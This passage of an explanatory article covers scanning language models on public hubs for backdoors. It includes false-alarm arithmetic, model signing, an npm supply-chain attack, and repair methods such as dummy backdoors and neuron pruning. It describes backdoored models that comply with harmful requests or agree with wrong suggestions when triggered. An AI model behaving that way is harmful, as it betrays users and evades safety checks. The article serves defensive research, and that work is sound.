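Only 88 of the 10,087 flags are correct, or about 0.9%. The general formula is

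share of flags that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of models with backdoors, s is the share of backdoors that the scanner catches, and f is its false positive rate. If 1 in 100 models had a backdoor, the same scanner's flags would be correct 47% of the time. If only one model in the million had a backdoor, there would be about 10,000 false alarms and at most one correct flag.

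The computing would be manageable. If each scan took ten minutes on one graphics processor, 1,000 processors could scan the million models in about a week. Investigating the flags would be harder. If each took a day, 10,087 flags would take one analyst about 45 years.

Running a second test on the flagged models helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. The table assumes that all the tests are equally accurate and that a model stays on the list only if it fails every one.

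| Tests failed | Backdoored models left | Clean models left | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 88 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two | 77 | 100 | 44% |
| Three | 68 | 1 | 99% |

Three tests produce a list of flagged models that is almost entirely correct, but they miss 32 of the 100 backdoored models, while a single test misses 12.

Real tests are unlikely to be independent. A clean model with a natural trojan may trigger false alarms in two scanners for the same reason. If 10% of the first test's false alarms also fail the second test, about 1,000 clean models are still flagged instead of 100, and only 7% of the flags are correct. Tests can also miss the same backdoors. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests that backdoors planted in the first stage of training may use the same components as the model's normal processing. Several tests that look for unusual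 activations could then all miss them.

Adding a "suspicious" verdict for doubtful cases may only move false alarms into that category. In one set of results in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled 17 clean models "suspicious". A hub would have had to check all 18 "suspicious" models to avoid missing the fifth backdoor. The paper cautions that the scanner is not a general way to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

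Even the 1% false positive rate in the example is only an assumption. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but this doesn't mean its true rate is close to zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that N clean models all pass is

(1 − p)ᴺ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so a test with no false positives among N clean models is still compatible with a rate of about 3/N. For 13 models, 3/N is 23%, and an exact calculation gives 21%. At that rate, the scanner would wrongly flag more than 200,000 of the hub's models.

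Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would take a test on about 300 clean models with no false alarms. The rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000 for half the flags in the example to be correct. Showing a rate that low would take about 34,000 clean models, more than three times as many as TrojAI's testers produced in the whole programme.

The same rule applies to searches for backdoors. If a perfect detector found none in 10,000 randomly chosen models, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 backdoored models on this hub.

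Scanning for malicious code is much easier, because the scanner looks for actions that ordinary model files rarely need. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) ran such a scanner on 77,974 PyTorch and Keras models from Hugging Face and flagged 23. Even if all 23 were false alarms, the false positive rate would be 0.03%. At that rate, a million files would produce about 300 flags, which a small team could check.

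### What a signature proves

Records of where a model came from can narrow the search without anyone examining its weights. To sign a model with a system such as OpenSSF Model Signing, the publisher's software typically calculates a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest with a secret key. The user's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key.

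A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For an AI model, it can name the training datasets, the base model and the software used, but users have to trust the publisher to list them accurately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to choose models whose documentation lists their sources of training data and their known limitations.

A record of a model's ancestry shows which model it was fine-tuned from. If someone finds a backdoor in a base model with 500 fine-tuned versions, defenders can use these records to find the 500 models to check next. They can also use them to choose the right reference model for weight analysis. A publisher could lie about a model's ancestry, but a hub that holds both models can check the claim by comparing their weights, which usually stay similar after ordinary fine-tuning.

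A valid signature shows who published a file and that it is unchanged, but not that the file is clean. The Australian guidance says this about hashes and signatures in general, and the talk listed by OWASP applies it to signed models and AI bills of materials.

According to Microsoft's *Preinstall persistence inside Red Hat npm Miasma credential stealing campaign* (2026), attackers tampered with ordinary software in June 2026 by altering 32 packages that the software company Red Hat published on npm, a public store of JavaScript code. More than 90 versions of the packages were malicious, and installing one ran a program that searched the computer for passwords and access keys.

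The packages had valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements identifying the automated system that built a file. Hartman (2026), in *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, explains that the attackers took over a Red Hat employee's account on GitHub, where the company keeps its code, and added their own steps to the build process. Red Hat's real system then built and published the malicious packages, so the attestations were accurate. The malware also tried to spread to other publishers' packages, and Microsoft says the malware used forged attestations for those.

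The same thing could happen to a model if its publisher unknowingly trains it on poisoned data. The model might also look more normal than the Red Hat packages did, because poisoning its training data doesn't change the number of weights or the size of the model file. Hartman reports that the main file in the Red Hat packages grew from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes.

The Australian guidance also suggests reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a product's components and instructions so that users can build it themselves and compare the result. For a language model, this would mean repeating the training, which few users could afford. Small differences in hardware or software can also lead to different weights even when nothing is wrong.

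Provenance can still make scanning more effective by helping the hub decide where to look first. Suppose 900,000 of the hub's models have a verified publisher and a known ancestry, and 80 of the 100 backdoored models are among the other 100,000. If the hub scans only those 100,000, it finds about 70 backdoors and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Nearly 7% of its flags are correct, compared with 0.9% when it scans every model. But it would miss the 20 backdoored models from verified publishers, and those might have the most users.

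### What to do with a flagged model

When most flags are wrong, a single flag is a reason to pause and investigate. A hub could suspend downloads of the model while it runs a second test and asks the publisher for training records. A company that already uses the model could go back to an earlier version. The Australian guidance recommends keeping a registry of model versions that have passed verification and testing, which would make going back easier. It also recommends quarantining outside data on isolated systems until automated tests are complete.

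Discarding a flagged model is often the best choice for a user who can easily find another. It is a poor policy for a whole hub, because deleting every flagged model in the example would remove 9,999 clean models along with 88 backdoored ones.

A developer who still has the training data can remove suspicious examples and train again from a trusted starting point. This may cost little for a small fine-tune but can be extremely expensive for a large base model. The backdoor will return if enough poisoned examples remain in the data.

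Another option is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the suspect model. Reese told SIGNAL Media that this was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers". It can work because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger, so the smaller model is never trained on the target behaviour. But the smaller model could still pick up unwanted traits through subliminal learning.

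### Can a backdoor be removed?

TrojAI began studying repair in its second phase, in 2022, but Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved. Two methods published in 2026 reduced attack success rates sharply in tests, although both rely on information that a defender may not have.

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one and then training it away. They had noticed that backdoors with the same purpose, such as making a model comply with harmful requests, change its activations in similar ways even when their triggers are as different as a rare word and a Shakespearean writing style. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by different types of trigger had a cosine similarity of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

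The defender plants a dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known trigger, such as "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer. The training data also includes refusals of harmful requests without the trigger, so that the model doesn't become less safe in general. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests with the same trigger, now paired with refusals. This removes the dummy backdoor and also weakens the unknown backdoor if it relies on the same parts of the model.

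The team tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Attack success rates fell from between 55% and 93% to between 0% and 7%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how it compared with two other methods:

| Unknown trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR, an earlier repair method | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
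| A sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 2% |

BEEAR nearly matched the new method on the random string, but it cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy method slightly raised Llama's helpfulness score for all three triggers, but it lowered the score of Mistral, another of the models, by 10% to 13%.

The main weakness is that the defender has to know what the unknown backdoor does. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult users didn't reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. To repair the "Quartz ledger:" model, a defender would have to guess that its backdoor makes it agree with wrong suggestions. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummy backdoors with different purposes, but this would take more resources and might damage the model. They also haven't tested the method against attackers who know about it.

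DeCNIP, from Li and colleagues, makes a more targeted change. It first searches for strings that make the model comply with harmful requests. Most of these strings are meaningless and look nothing like the planted trigger, but on average they work almost as well. DeCNIP then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with such a string, harmful requests without one, and ordinary requests. Neurons that react strongly to the string are likely to be involved in the backdoor.

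For Llama 2 7B, DeCNIP selects a neuron with a positive activation only if the activation rises by more than 1 and by more than 25%. A rise from 2 to 3.5 meets both conditions, but a rise from 10 to 11.2 is only 12%. DeCNIP also selects some neurons whose activation changes sign. It then multiplies the weights connected to the selected neurons by 0.01, which almost switches them off. On average this affects about 0.1% of a model's neurons.

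Across five models and four kinds of attack, the average success rate of the planted triggers fell from 65.18% to 2.52%, compared with 22.61% after ordinary fine-tuning. The models kept about 97% of their normal performance. However, on Llama 2 7B, the triggers still worked for 10.45% of harmful requests.

A real defender might also get worse results, because one setting in the experiment was based on how often the planted trigger worked, which a defender wouldn't know. DeCNIP is designed for backdoors that switch off refusals, so it wouldn't apply directly to a model that gives wrong capital cities.

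In both studies, the researchers knew the planted triggers, so they could measure how often they still worked after the repair. Someone repairing a suspicious download doesn't know the trigger, so they can't run this test. If the repaired model behaves well, the backdoor may be gone, or the defender may not have found the trigger.

Repair could still be useful when a scanner produces many false alarms, provided it doesn't harm clean models. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a clean model on a small amount of trusted data and merge its weights with the suspect's to dilute any backdoor. They report that this lowers attack success rates by up to 98% and doesn't reduce the accuracy of models that had no backdoor. A company could therefore repair a flagged model without first proving that it was corrupted. But it would need suitable clean data for each model, which a hub with a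 million models wouldn't have.

### Who would do the work?

Hubs are the natural place for routine scanning because one scan can protect everyone who downloads a model. They already scan files for malicious code and can compare a fine-tuned model with its base when both are on the hub. But hubs usually don't have the training data and can't know how each customer will use a model. Companies that develop models have the training data and records, so they are better placed to prevent poisoning.

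Buyers know what they need a model to do and can test it on that task. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations either have a dedicated team test AI models before using them in critical systems or rely on a certification body. Few buyers could do all of this testing themselves. Security companies may do some of it, as CrowdStrike proposes with its scanner for LoRA models.

The certification body would resemble the "Underwriters Lab" for AI models that Reese suggested to SIGNAL Media. It could examine a few hundred important models thoroughly instead of scanning a million quickly. A 1% false positive rate across 200 models would produce about two false alarms, and staff could investigate both. The body could also run sealed tests of commercial scanners, as TrojAI did, so that buyers wouldn't have to rely on the sellers' figures.

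A certificate would have to apply to one exact version of a model, identified by its hash. Any later fine-tuning would produce an untested version. The certificate would show that the model had passed certain tests, but the model could still have a backdoor.

### Laws and official guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on "pre-trained components used in training" (model poisoning). A company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model would have to consider whether someone had poisoned that model. The Act doesn't require any particular scanner or set an acceptable error rate.

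Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The US agency NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that gives each type of attack a code. The taxonomy provides a common vocabulary but doesn't impose legal duties. The Australian guidance matches data poisoning to five of NIST's codes and model poisoning to three.

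The Australian Cyber Security Centre updated this guidance in March 2026. Agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, support it. It recommends that organisations treat everything they download from the web as untrusted, use file formats that can't run code, and test models before and during use. It also recommends that contracts set out each side's security responsibilities and that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them. Under the guidance, each organisation decides which of these measures its own risks justify.
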